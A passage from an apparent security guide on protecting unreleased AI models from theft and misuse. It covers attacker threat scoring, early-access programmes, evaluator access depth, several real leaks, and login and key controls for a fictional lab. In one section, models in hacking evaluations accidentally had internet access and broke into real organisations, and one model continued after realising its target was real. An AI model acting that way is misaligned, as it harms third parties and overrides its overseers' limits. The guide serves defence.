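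| Route | Skill required | Can Larkfield undo it? | Score for a curious hobbyist | Score for a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor portal | Little, with a contractor's help | Mostly | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | 40% × 10 = 4 |
| Evaluator's API | Some, to steal a key | Mostly | 2% × 5 = 0.1 | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| Cloud host | Very great, or an insider's help | No | 0.001% × 1,000 = 0.01 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |

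If Larkfield mainly fears hobbyists, the portal ranks first. With 3,000 contractors, there is a fair chance that one has curious friends, and something similar probably happened at Anthropic in April. The evaluator's API ranks a close second, because a version without refusals is worth more to an intruder. The two scores differ only by a factor of two, well within the error of the guesses, so Larkfield should treat them as roughly equal. The cloud host barely matters, since a hobbyist has almost no chance of getting terabytes of weights out of a professional data centre.

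### When the feared attacker is a state

When the attacker is a state, the cloud host moves from last place to first by a wide margin. The portal would overtake it only if the cloud host's chance of success fell from 5% to below 0.4%, so the cloud host would still rank first if Larkfield's 5% estimate were ten times too high.

The chance rises so much partly because a state can recruit insiders. Delaney and Maheshwari analyse insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. An administrator at the cloud host may already have means and opportunity, and a state can supply the motive with money or threats.

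The portal's score also rises, from 0.2 to 4, and remains higher than the score for the evaluator's API. A state can send someone to apply for a contractor's job rather than wait for a contractor to be careless. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that a hostile person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors before April 2026. A state would also do more with the access than a hobbyist would, such as looking for flaws in another country's software.

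Changing the attacker can add routes as well as reorder them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* gives both theft and sabotage as China's motives, while a hobbyist has no reason to sabotage a model. Once Larkfield takes sabotage seriously, its table needs a new row for everyone who can change the weights or the training data.

Work should sometimes start lower down the ranking. Larkfield should probably begin by limiting each portal account to its assigned model, which is fairly cheap and helps against both attackers. Defending the weights against a state costs far more, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that no company can address such threats alone. Larkfield might decide that it can't do this yet, as Anthropic did in February when it placed state attackers outside its threat model and explained that stopping them would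 take more investment than it had so far made. Larkfield should still keep the cloud host in its table as an accepted risk, so that whoever approves the launch knows about it.

Attackers combine routes, and scoring each one separately doesn't show this. A portal account, for example, might reveal the names of other models or the address of an internal server, which would make the next step easier. Hurel and colleagues similarly note that attackers can use low-rated access for reconnaissance.

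The scores also depend on the inventory being accurate. Suppose Larkfield discovers that the portal's filters have been off all along, as Anthropic's were. An intruder there would then get something closer to the evaluator's helpful-only version. If the harm from a hobbyist rises to the same 5 points, the portal's score rises from 0.2 to 1, ten times the API's, ending the near tie.

The skill column will probably go out of date fastest. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, so a route that requires a professional today may soon be open to an amateur with a good model. Delaney and Maheshwari recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Larkfield could redo its ranking then too, and whenever it adds a partner or vendor.

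## Choosing partners and setting the terms of access

A developer deliberately opens some of the routes in its threat model when it gives evaluators, government testers and launch customers early access to a model. Because it controls that access, it can reduce the risk before anyone logs in. It has to decide who needs the model, how much of its inner workings they should see, where it will run, how long they will have it and what contract they will sign.

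### Who needs access

A partner has a good claim to early access if it can do something before launch that the developer can't do alone. A company that maintains an operating system can fix the flaws a model finds in it, and an independent evaluator can check the developer's test results. A customer that only wants a product ready for launch day has a weaker claim, since it could often build the product with an older model and switch later.

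Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners mostly for what they could fix. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* credits these early partners with finding more than 10,000 serious flaws. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

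OpenAI instead lets individuals and organisations apply to its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of a larger project called Daybreak. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Taking applications brings in small teams of defenders that a developer might never have thought to invite, but it also lets attackers apply. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

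OpenAI limits the damage from choosing the wrong partner by offering different levels of access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model without the usual cybersecurity filters, while Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, the general-purpose model with Blue access completed only 2.0% because it still refused nearly everything, while the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. A stolen Red login would therefore be much more useful to an attacker, so OpenAI can grant Blue access more freely.

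OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for software developers, gives the exact identifier that a program needs to call the model, but says that using it requires separate approval and setup. If OpenAI's servers enforce this, guessing a model's name, as outsiders reportedly did with Mythos, is not enough to get access.

Some partners serve customers of their own. Trusted Access for Cyber began as a programme for internal use only, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI also started letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in what they sell. OpenAI expanded this partner programme in August. The security companies don't pass their model access on to customers, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. This keeps the number of logins down, but customers' requests may still reach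 the model through the product, so the developer depends on the security company to notice a customer with bad intentions.

Governments want early access so that they can judge risks to the public for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models in several areas that matter for security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shifted its focus to national security in 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and now also looks for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems. A US executive order of 2026 also provides for a government preview of new models, but the preview is voluntary, so a developer can still negotiate the terms.

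| Programme | Who gets access | Purpose | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations that Anthropic chose | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Meeting Anthropic's security requirements |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak Blue and Red) | Applicants whom OpenAI approves | Defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test | Identity check; internal use only |
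| Daybreak Cyber Partner Program | Approved security companies | Security products and services | The company keeps the model access to itself |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | Tests of security-related abilities | Agreed with each developer |
| US CAISI | Government testers | National security evaluations | Voluntary agreement with each developer |
| US executive order of 2026 | US government | Preview before release | Voluntary |

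The programmes tend to grow. Glasswing quadrupled within about two months, and in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. More defenders can then fix more flaws, but each also has a login that someone could steal.

### How the number of users changes the risk

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional lab with a model that is good at finding software flaws, plans an eight-week preview. Assume that each user has a 0.5% chance per year of losing their login to an attacker. Eight weeks is 8/52 of a year, so one user gets through the preview safely with a probability of 0.995^(8/52), or about 99.92%. For *n* users, the chance that an attacker gets at least one login is:

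1 − 0.995^(*n* × 8/52)

The chance of at least one stolen login is about 7% with 100 users and about 79% with 2,000. With 2,000 users, Larkfield should expect one or two stolen logins. To keep the chance below 10%, it could admit no more than 136 people.

Larkfield could also shorten the preview to four weeks. With 2,000 users, the chance would then be about 54%, the same as for 1,000 users over eight weeks. Protecting each login better would help more. If that cut the yearly risk per user to 0.05%, the chance for 2,000 users over eight weeks would fall from 79% to 14%.

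The formula assumes that users lose their logins independently, but often they don't. A breach at one vendor, or a malicious software update like the one that hit Mercor, can expose many logins at once. If the average risk per user stays the same, this clustering makes a theft during the preview less likely but worse when it happens. In the extreme case, where an attacker gets either all 2,000 logins or none, the chance of a theft is about 0.08%. A real programme lies somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

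The 0.5% is also an assumption, and a team that has its own figure should use that instead. The team has to apply the rate to the number of people with access, not the number of partners. A programme with 200 organisations reaches 2,000 users if each gives access to ten employees. The platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models had about 50,000 users, and at the same assumed rate about 39 of them would lose a login in eight weeks.

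### How deep the access should go

Evaluators and developers disagree most about how much of a model's inner workings an outsider should see. Evaluators say black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers, is not enough for sound testing. Developers worry that any deeper access will help someone steal the model.

Charnock and colleagues make the evaluators' case that black-box testing may miss a dangerous ability, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. It has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

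Deeper access helps with these problems. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer without collecting thousands of samples. One who can retrain the model can find abilities that its refusals were hiding. Researchers have also altered a model's internal state during a test and found harmful behaviour that prompting missed.

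The developers' fears have a technical basis too. Researchers have worked out part of the weights of commercial models from their outputs, and deeper access makes this easier. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Neither side has a long track record. Much of the evidence for deeper testing comes from models whose weights are public, so it's less clear how much such testing would add for the largest closed models. The research also overlaps. Stephen Casper, who led an influential 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient, is one of Charnock's co-authors, and Hurel and colleagues rely on that 2024 paper too. On the other side, most of the thefts and leaks that Hurel and colleagues describe had nothing to do with evaluators. For a model with dangerous abilities, the case for deeper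 access is probably stronger, because a developer that misses one of those abilities may release the model to everybody.

A developer can give evaluators much of what they want without showing them the model's internals. It can turn off the safety filters, show them the model's written reasoning and let them query a helpful-only version. This makes a failed test easier to interpret, because the evaluator can tell whether the model couldn't do something or refused to. But it also means that anyone else who gets hold of the evaluator's login could do more harm with it.

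Documents can also help evaluators. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. A statement like that gives an evaluator useful context but is almost useless to a thief. An evaluator would learn much more from full transcripts of internal tests, but these may contain hazardous information or ways around the safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update. For a model with significantly greater abilities, they suggest grey-box access, which includes some of the model's internals. They reserve white-box access for cases such as a very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it, so developers and evaluators still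 have to agree on it case by case.

### Where the model runs

Most partners can use a model that stays on the developer's servers. They send prompts over the internet, and the developer can record what they do and cut them off at any time. An API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools, so hosted access can still be fairly deep. A cloud company can also host the model, in which case it belongs in the threat model too. OpenAI's terms, for example, cover customers who use its cyber models through Amazon Bedrock.

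For deeper tests, evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, such as background checks, escorts and a ban on connecting outside devices to the network. Other industries use similar arrangements when auditors or inspectors need to see sensitive material. A secure room addresses much of the developers' fear of theft, since nobody can take terabytes of weights if the machines have no usable ports and no way to send data out. It also gives evaluators the access they have asked for.

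It settles only part of the dispute. Visitors can still remember a design choice, and the developer has to find staff to run the room. The company being assessed also watches the evaluators work, and they probably have fewer of their own tools and less time. If the developer controls everything the evaluators see, outsiders may reasonably question the results' independence.

Some technical methods could one day do the same job remotely. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that can run a test on the weights without showing them to the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a claim about its model without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

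The last option is to give the partner a copy of the weights. The partner can then run any test it likes, at its own pace and without the developer watching. But it has to protect the weights as well as the developer does, which few evaluators could do. A government laboratory with classified computers might be an exception.

| Arrangement | What the partner can do | What could leak | Can the developer end access? |
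|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted queries | Send prompts, and use whatever deeper tools the API offers | Answers, and any internals the API reveals | Yes, at once |
| Supervised secure room | Inspect and alter the model's internals | Mainly what people remember | Yes, by ending the visit |
| Weights delivered to the partner | Anything, unsupervised | The whole model | No |

### Three leaks by people who had permission

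Developers have learned some of this from partners who passed their access on. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied, were approved and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not get them back. Two US senators complained in a letter that Meta had released LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model", as Hurel and colleagues recount.

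Meta had a licence but no technical control to enforce it. If it had hosted the model and let researchers query it, most of them could still have done useful work, though not those who needed to study the weights. Meta instead dropped the restriction for the next version, Llama 2, and released it for general download in July 2023, which made a leak largely pointless. Developers of closed models usually let outside evaluators query a model without giving them a copy.

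In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its responses resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older model, and Mistral had hidden an identifying watermark in the copy.

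A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, and the threat of being traced may deter some people. But a watermark can't stop anyone from copying a file or recover the file afterwards. The customer had no control that stopped an employee from taking the weights out of the company. Hurel and colleagues now recommend that outsiders who need to work with weights do so inside secure enclaves or in systems that block exports. This customer may have wanted only to use the model, in which case hosted access would have been enough.

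The third leak gave the public access to a model but not to its weights. In November 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page where anyone could make videos with it. They were protesting that OpenAI had used them as unpaid testers and for publicity. Sora ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company was able to suspend early access for all the testers about three hours later.

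The artists' credentials apparently worked for anyone who used the page. Tying access to particular people and devices, or setting a low limit on videos per account, would have made the protest harder. A stricter contract might have helped less, because the artists wanted publicity and were prepared to break the rules to get it. Paying them, or listening to their complaints earlier, might have removed their motive.

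OpenAI's current cybersecurity terms are much more specific about who may use the model. The company approves individual user accounts and forbids partners to share them or to pass the model's abilities on to others without written consent. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. There is no public evidence that the Sora leak prompted these rules. The key protects against a thief who has learned a password, but a user determined to share their access may still find a way.

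### How long access should last

Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious problems. They can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. With the 20 business days in the EU's code, they can adapt their methods to the model and have more confidence in their results.

Security is a weak reason to keep evaluations short when few people take part. Larkfield's outside evaluator has 12 people on the job. At the assumed rate of 0.5% per person per year, the chance that an attacker steals at least one of their logins is about 0.1% over one week and 0.5% over four. The three extra weeks allow a much better test, which justifies the small added risk. For a preview with 2,000 users, the same extension would raise the chance from about 18% to 54%.

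There are other reasons to keep evaluations short. The developer's staff have to supervise them, and a longer test may delay the launch. The model may also change so much during those four weeks that the evaluators test a different version from the one the developer releases.

Whatever period the two sides choose, the accounts should expire automatically. Evaluators sometimes need to return to an old version to check a result. The developer can then reopen the account for a few days, which is safer than leaving it open in case they ask.

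### What a contract can do

The contract for Trusted Access for Cyber shows what a developer can demand from a customer. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application page, includes the contract in English. The customer may give access only to its own staff with a valid need, and is responsible for everything done with its credentials. If it reasonably suspects that someone else has used them, it must tell OpenAI immediately. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary.

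The customer also takes on a large financial risk. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. This gives the customer a strong reason to protect its logins, but it might also make the customer hesitate to report a theft, since the report could lead to a very large bill. A developer that wants early warnings could promise to limit the liability of partners who report promptly.

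Such terms would suit few evaluators. A small non-profit can't cover unlimited damages, and its job is to try to make the model misbehave. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers instead promise not to hold evaluators liable for good-faith research. Governments also need separate terms. OpenAI's contract exempts government bodies from covering OpenAI's costs where the law prohibits them from agreeing to do so. Contractors with government access may use the models only for approved government work.

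A contract can also be too strict. Under the original Glasswing terms, partners had to keep what Mythos found within the programme, even when the same flaw might affect organisations outside it. Anthropic relaxed this in May, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners may now share findings with other security teams, regulators, the makers of open-source software and the press, provided they follow the usual rules for responsible disclosure. The change lets the findings that justified giving partners access reach the people who need them, while the model remains restricted.

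Contracts work best on organisations that have money and a reputation to lose. They do little to stop an employee with a grudge, and nothing to stop a thief who never signed one. A developer needs technical controls and daily routines to guard against both.

### RUSI's controls and who is responsible

Hurel and colleagues match controls to most of the risks in their framework and say who is responsible for each group of controls. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and treat nearly all the others as a joint responsibility. The table is a shortened version of their list.

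| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (joint, except where marked) | Contractual controls (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; secure enclaves; systems that block exports | Access limited to the evaluation; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; protection for individual records in training data; API functions limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns (developer alone) | Ban on using the work to compete; ban on collecting answers for distillation |
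| Jailbreak | Isolated retraining; restricted access to the parts used for training on human feedback | Agreed process for reporting flaws; limited testing period | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Levels of access based on clearance or task | Vetting; agreed process for reporting dangerous abilities | Deadline in hours for reporting abilities with harmful uses; protection for good-faith research |
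| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect or block data leaks; secure places to handle data | Security training; plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents; shared security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; least privilege | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; security assessment before access |
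| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access; checklist for ending it | End date; termination procedure; search for dormant accounts |

The list is a sensible starting point, and most of it comes from ordinary computer security. It has no row for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. A developer that lets evaluators retrain a model could address this by giving them a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, so that their changes can't reach the version it plans to release.

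The division of responsibility is less helpful, because 13 of the 21 groups of controls are joint, eight belong to the developer and none belong to the evaluator alone. Yet only the evaluator can do some of the work, such as training its staff or removing a former employee's access. And if both sides are responsible for monitoring unusual activity, each may assume that the other is doing it. The contract should split each joint control into tasks and name who is responsible for each. For monitoring, the developer might watch the API logs while the evaluator checks its own devices, with an agreed phone number for each to call.

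### When nobody confirms that a test is isolated

In 2026 a misunderstanding over one such task had serious consequences. Irregular, the company that tests models' hacking skills, ran environments in which models tried to break into fictional companies. The models were not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told the models they had none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the models connected without either company knowing.

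In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems at three organisations through the connection. Two of them told Anthropic they hadn't noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. The models were running without their usual filters and monitoring, so isolation was the main safeguard.

Other developers had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue. Constantin sees this as a failure to manage a supplier rather than as four laboratories losing control of their models. That is mostly right, but it slightly understates the models' role, because in Anthropic's worst case an older model realised that it was attacking a real company and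 continued.

The connection was probably open for some time. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April, and it didn't discover them until late July. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls were not in place for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, by which he presumably meant the day Irregular found out.

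In these incidents, the models reached systems outside their test environments, but no intruder is known to have entered those environments. Anthropic says the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems, so its weights were probably not at risk. But an unnoticed connection could also help someone reach a test environment from outside or send transcripts out of it. Four developers used the same supplier, so one mistake there affected them all. A developer can't rely on its competitors having already vetted a vendor.

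Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It plans to check its vendors more rigorously and to make its fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI similarly advises its Daybreak customers to keep security work away from the open internet and to test the boundaries regularly.

Larkfield could cover this with one line in its contract with the evaluator. Before each round of tests and after every change to the setup, the evaluator's engineer would try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and send the result to a named person at Larkfield. The tests couldn't start until that person had confirmed that the attempt failed.

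## Controlling logins, keys and model permissions

A contract can specify who may use a pre-release model, but only the developer's servers can block everyone else, and they must check permission on every request. A missing check is easy to overlook because authorised users' requests succeed with or without it.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional lab, hires a second outside evaluator, Fernhill, to test its release candidate for six weeks. Fernhill assigns 25 people to the test.

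### One request from laptop to model

A Fernhill tester starts the day by signing in with a hardware security key, which identifies them to Larkfield. The laptop then proves its identity by signing a short message with a secret that never leaves its security chip. Larkfield can recognise the signature because it registered the laptop before the evaluation.

In return, the laptop gets a token, a string of characters that programs attach to each request so the tester doesn't have to keep signing in. Larkfield records which account and laptop the token belongs to and when it expires.

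The tester's first prompt goes to a gateway, a server that every request must pass through to reach a model. The gateway checks that the request came from Fernhill's network, that the token is still valid and that the registered laptop signed the request. It then checks that the account is entitled to use the requested model and has not passed its end date. If every check succeeds, the gateway sends the prompt to the model's server, which accepts connections only from the gateway.

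A user's purpose is the hardest thing to check, because a server can't detect why someone sends a prompt. Larkfield can give each project a code, require that code with every request and set limits that suit the project. Someone who uses the access for other work then has to label that work falsely, which at least leaves a record.

A developer can also build part of this check into the model, as OpenAI does with its levels of cybersecurity access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request to attack a live server. The general-purpose model offered a safer check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it against a test service.

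All these checks have to run on Larkfield's side, since anyone who controls a laptop can remove a check that runs there.

### Why an unguessable name is not enough

Outsiders reportedly found Mythos by guessing its location, so one obvious remedy is to give models names that nobody can guess. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16^32 (about 3 × 10^38) possible values, far too many to try.

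But a model's name can leak, and then an intruder doesn't need to guess it. eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* describes how the name of an unreleased model appeared in public changes to OpenAI's code, which staff scrubbed within hours. An employee also posted, then deleted, a screenshot of a menu showing the name. Programs need a model's name to call it, so the name ends up in settings files, error messages and logs. Hurel and colleagues list the name among the things that even a black-box evaluator may receive.

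A secret name is in effect one password that every user shares. Larkfield couldn't revoke it for one tester without changing it for all 25, and couldn't tell who had passed it on. Using one takes almost no effort, so it is still a reasonable extra precaution.

An entitlement check works even if outsiders know a model's name. The server keeps a list of permitted models for each account and refuses requests for any others. The list should specify exact versions. If Larkfield entitled Fernhill to a family of models, a tester cleared for the release candidate could also call the helpful-only version, and any new checkpoint as soon as someone created it. Nicknames such as "latest" cause a similar problem because the model they refer to can change, so the gateway has to work out which model a nickname means before it checks the list.

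Exact lists cost time. Someone at Larkfield has to add each new checkpoint by hand, and a day's delay matters in a six-week evaluation.

The wording of a refusal can also reveal that a model exists. In *GPT-5-Codex does not exist error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got the message that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". This wording suits an unreleased model because it doesn't confirm a correct guess, as long as users get the same message for invented names and for real models they can't access.

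### What people could do with the Codex menu

Around 21 April 2026, the names of unreleased models appeared in the menu of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They included GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. OpenAI removed them within hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some Pro users saw the list, while the newsletter Universe of AI wrote that GPT-5.5 had briefly been the default for all free and paid users.

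Screenshots from several people make it fairly certain that the names were visible. This does not establish that anyone could use the models, because the menu and the permission to use them come from different places. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture*, explains that Codex comes with a built-in list of models and refreshes it from OpenAI's servers. Users can also override the details on their own machines. Some set GPT-5.5's limit to a million tokens of text at once when it supported only 400,000, and their sessions failed because editing the list did not change what the model could handle.

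A model can also appear in the menu but fail to run. In another forum thread, *GPT-5.4 is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account*, a user selected GPT-5.4 from the menu and the server returned an error.

Some people reportedly did use GPT-5.5. PiunikaWeb describes a developer who said it fixed in three minutes a problem that had held them up for four hours, and another who asked it to design a web page before OpenAI withdrew it. *About to Be Released?* (King of Computer Media, 2026) illustrates the leak with two social media posts, but these are weaker evidence because they date from 19 and 20 April, before the names appeared. The people who posted them may have had access some other way, as OpenAI says nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release.

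Some people therefore probably did use GPT-5.5 through the menu, but the evidence is a few users' reports. A reply labelled GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 wrote it, since a server can send the request to a different model. OpenAI's logs could show which model replied, but King of Computer Media found no formal statement from the company.

No comparable evidence exists for the other names. In *What Is OpenAI Glacier-Alpha?*, Dora looked for an identifier that a program could use to call glacier-alpha, found none, and concluded that the leak had shown only a name and a description.

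King of Computer Media attributes the leak to staff who sent the test environment's list to the public service by mistake, but gives no source. That mistake would explain why the names appeared, but not why GPT-5.5 replied. OpenAI may have already given customers permission to use GPT-5.5 in preparation for launch, and relied on the menu to hide it.

The harm was probably small. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying Codex users on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), though it held back the API version until it had added more cybersecurity safeguards. The same mistake two months before launch would have been more serious. A developer can prevent it by granting permission only at launch and testing beforehand that the server refuses calls to each unreleased model from an ordinary customer account.

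### The xAI key that stayed valid after a warning

Long before the Codex leak, a key to models at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, was publicly visible for about two months. On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found the key in a settings file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its automated system emailed the person who had posted the file. The person's address ended in x.ai, but nobody at GitGuardian looked further, because the email was one of hundreds like it.

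At the end of April, security researcher Philippe Caturegli wrote about the key on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian found that it still worked. The key's account had access to public Grok models, an apparently unreleased one called grok-2.5V, a research version and private models such as grok-spacex-2024-11-04. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by journalist Brian Krebs, counted at least 60 private and specially trained models.

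GitGuardian stopped investigating at that point and doesn't describe sending the models any prompts. As with Codex, a list of models doesn't prove that each would have responded, although GitGuardian told xAI that anyone could use the key as if they were its owner. GitGuardian's marketing chief told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker might alter a model, but the published findings don't show that the key allowed more than queries. xAI did not comment, and it is not publicly known whether anyone misused the key.

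GitGuardian wrote to xAI directly on 30 April, 59 days after the first warning. It had taken hours to find an address because xAI's site had no security.txt, a standard file listing where to report security problems. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. Within a few more hours, someone took down the code and revoked the key. xAI could evidently act within a day once the right people knew, but for the previous two months only one employee had been warned, and that person may never have read the email.

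xAI had a similar leak in July, when a US government employee posted another key. As KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported, this one opened at least 52 models, though it's unclear how many were unreleased. The employee's code came down soon after Caturegli sent a warning, but the key still worked when the story appeared. Anyone who had copied it could carry on, so the first step after a leak should be to revoke the key. Deleting the file can wait.

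Several controls would have limited the first leak. If the key had worked only from xAI's network, a stranger on the internet couldn't have used it. An entitlement list would have restricted the key to the models its owner needed. A token that expired after 15 minutes would probably have been useless by the time anybody found it.

### What stronger credentials cost

When 25 people share the "Fernhill" account, Larkfield's logs don't show which of them sent a prompt. When one of them leaves, Larkfield has to change the credential for the other 24. A shared account has to be set up only once, but individual accounts take perhaps a few hours more and are almost always worth the extra time. Automated tests are an exception, since no person is present when they run overnight. They need their own account, with a named owner and only the permissions that the test requires.

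A thief can trick someone into typing a password on a fake website, but a hardware key works only with the real one. In May, before the wider rule in September, OpenAI decided to require this kind of protection for individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models.

OpenAI's customers can buy two keys for $68, according to The Next Web, so equipping 25 testers would cost $1,700. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message, because a thief could use those instead of a key. OpenAI warns that its support staff can't restore access to these accounts. That is safer than having a help desk that a caller could trick, but a tester who loses both keys and the recovery codes could miss days of a short evaluation. As a compromise, Larkfield could allow recovery on a video call with the tester's manager.

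Hardware keys are also poorly suited to automated work because, as Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out, a person has to be there to use one. Tests can't run overnight if every API request needs a touch of the key. If only the first request needs one, a thief who later steals the session doesn't need the key.

Short-lived tokens reduce this problem. A tester might touch the key once in the morning, after which the laptop fetches a new token every 15 minutes until the evening. A stolen token soon expires, and if the gateway also requires the laptop's signature, the token won't work on another machine at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of basic security practices from an industry body of leading AI developers, advises against static or persistent credentials. However, if the service that issues the tokens fails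 for an hour, everyone loses access. Short-lived tokens also do little against malicious software on the tester's own laptop, which can use the signature and the open session just as the tester does.

A network allowlist, which lists the internet addresses that may connect, is cheap and stops most strangers. But testers who work from home have to connect through Fernhill's network first, where everyone in the company appears to come from the same few addresses, including people not involved in the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends always combining network checks with checks on the person and the device.

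Larkfield could also run unreleased models on a separate system with its own accounts and keys. A customer's ordinary key would then fail there even if someone made a mistake in the entitlement list, and a menu error like the one in Codex would reveal only names. This is the most expensive choice, because Larkfield has to maintain two systems and reserve computing power for one with few users. Evaluators would also test a slightly different system from the one customers will get. A separate system is probably justified for a model with dangerous abilities and excessive for a minor update.

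Automatic expiry causes little trouble until it interrupts a long test. Staff may then extend everyone's access by a month to avoid a repeat, which defeats the purpose of expiry. Warning users a week ahead and giving short extensions to named people make this less tempting.

### Subcontractors and people who change jobs

Departures are common enough to plan for. If we assume that 20% of Fernhill's staff leave each year, the chance that at least one of the 25 testers leaves during the six weeks is 1 − 0.8^(25 × 6/52), or about 47%. At 10% a year, it is still about 26%.

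Fernhill will usually know before Larkfield when a tester leaves. With single sign-on, testers log in through their own employer's system, so when Fernhill closes a leaver's work account, that person can no longer log in to Larkfield either. OpenAI accepts this arrangement from organisations in its cybersecurity programme if they confirm that their sign-on resists phishing. Larkfield could ask for a demonstration as well as a confirmation, in case Fernhill hasn't checked this properly.

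Single sign-on doesn't cut off a tester who moves to another team, because that person still works for Fernhill and can still log in. A subcontractor's worker with a guest account at Fernhill may also keep access after leaving the subcontractor, since Fernhill might hear about the departure late or never. Anyone who takes over Fernhill's sign-on system could also create accounts for employees who don't exist.

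Larkfield can deal with all three by keeping its own list of the 25 people and admitting only those who are on that list and active in Fernhill's project group. The list should name subcontractors individually, along with their employers, and their access could lapse every two weeks unless Fernhill renews it. This makes more work for Fernhill, so a partner with many subcontractors will probably object.

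API keys can keep working after their owner's login has been removed. A tester may have saved a key in a script on a shared server, where colleagues keep using it without knowing whose it is. Closing an account must therefore cancel every key and token the account created. If this breaks a colleague's script, the project can get its own key.

### A sample policy for 25 users

The policy below combines these choices for Fernhill. The numbers are starting points for a model with dangerous skills, and Larkfield could relax several of them for a less capable model.

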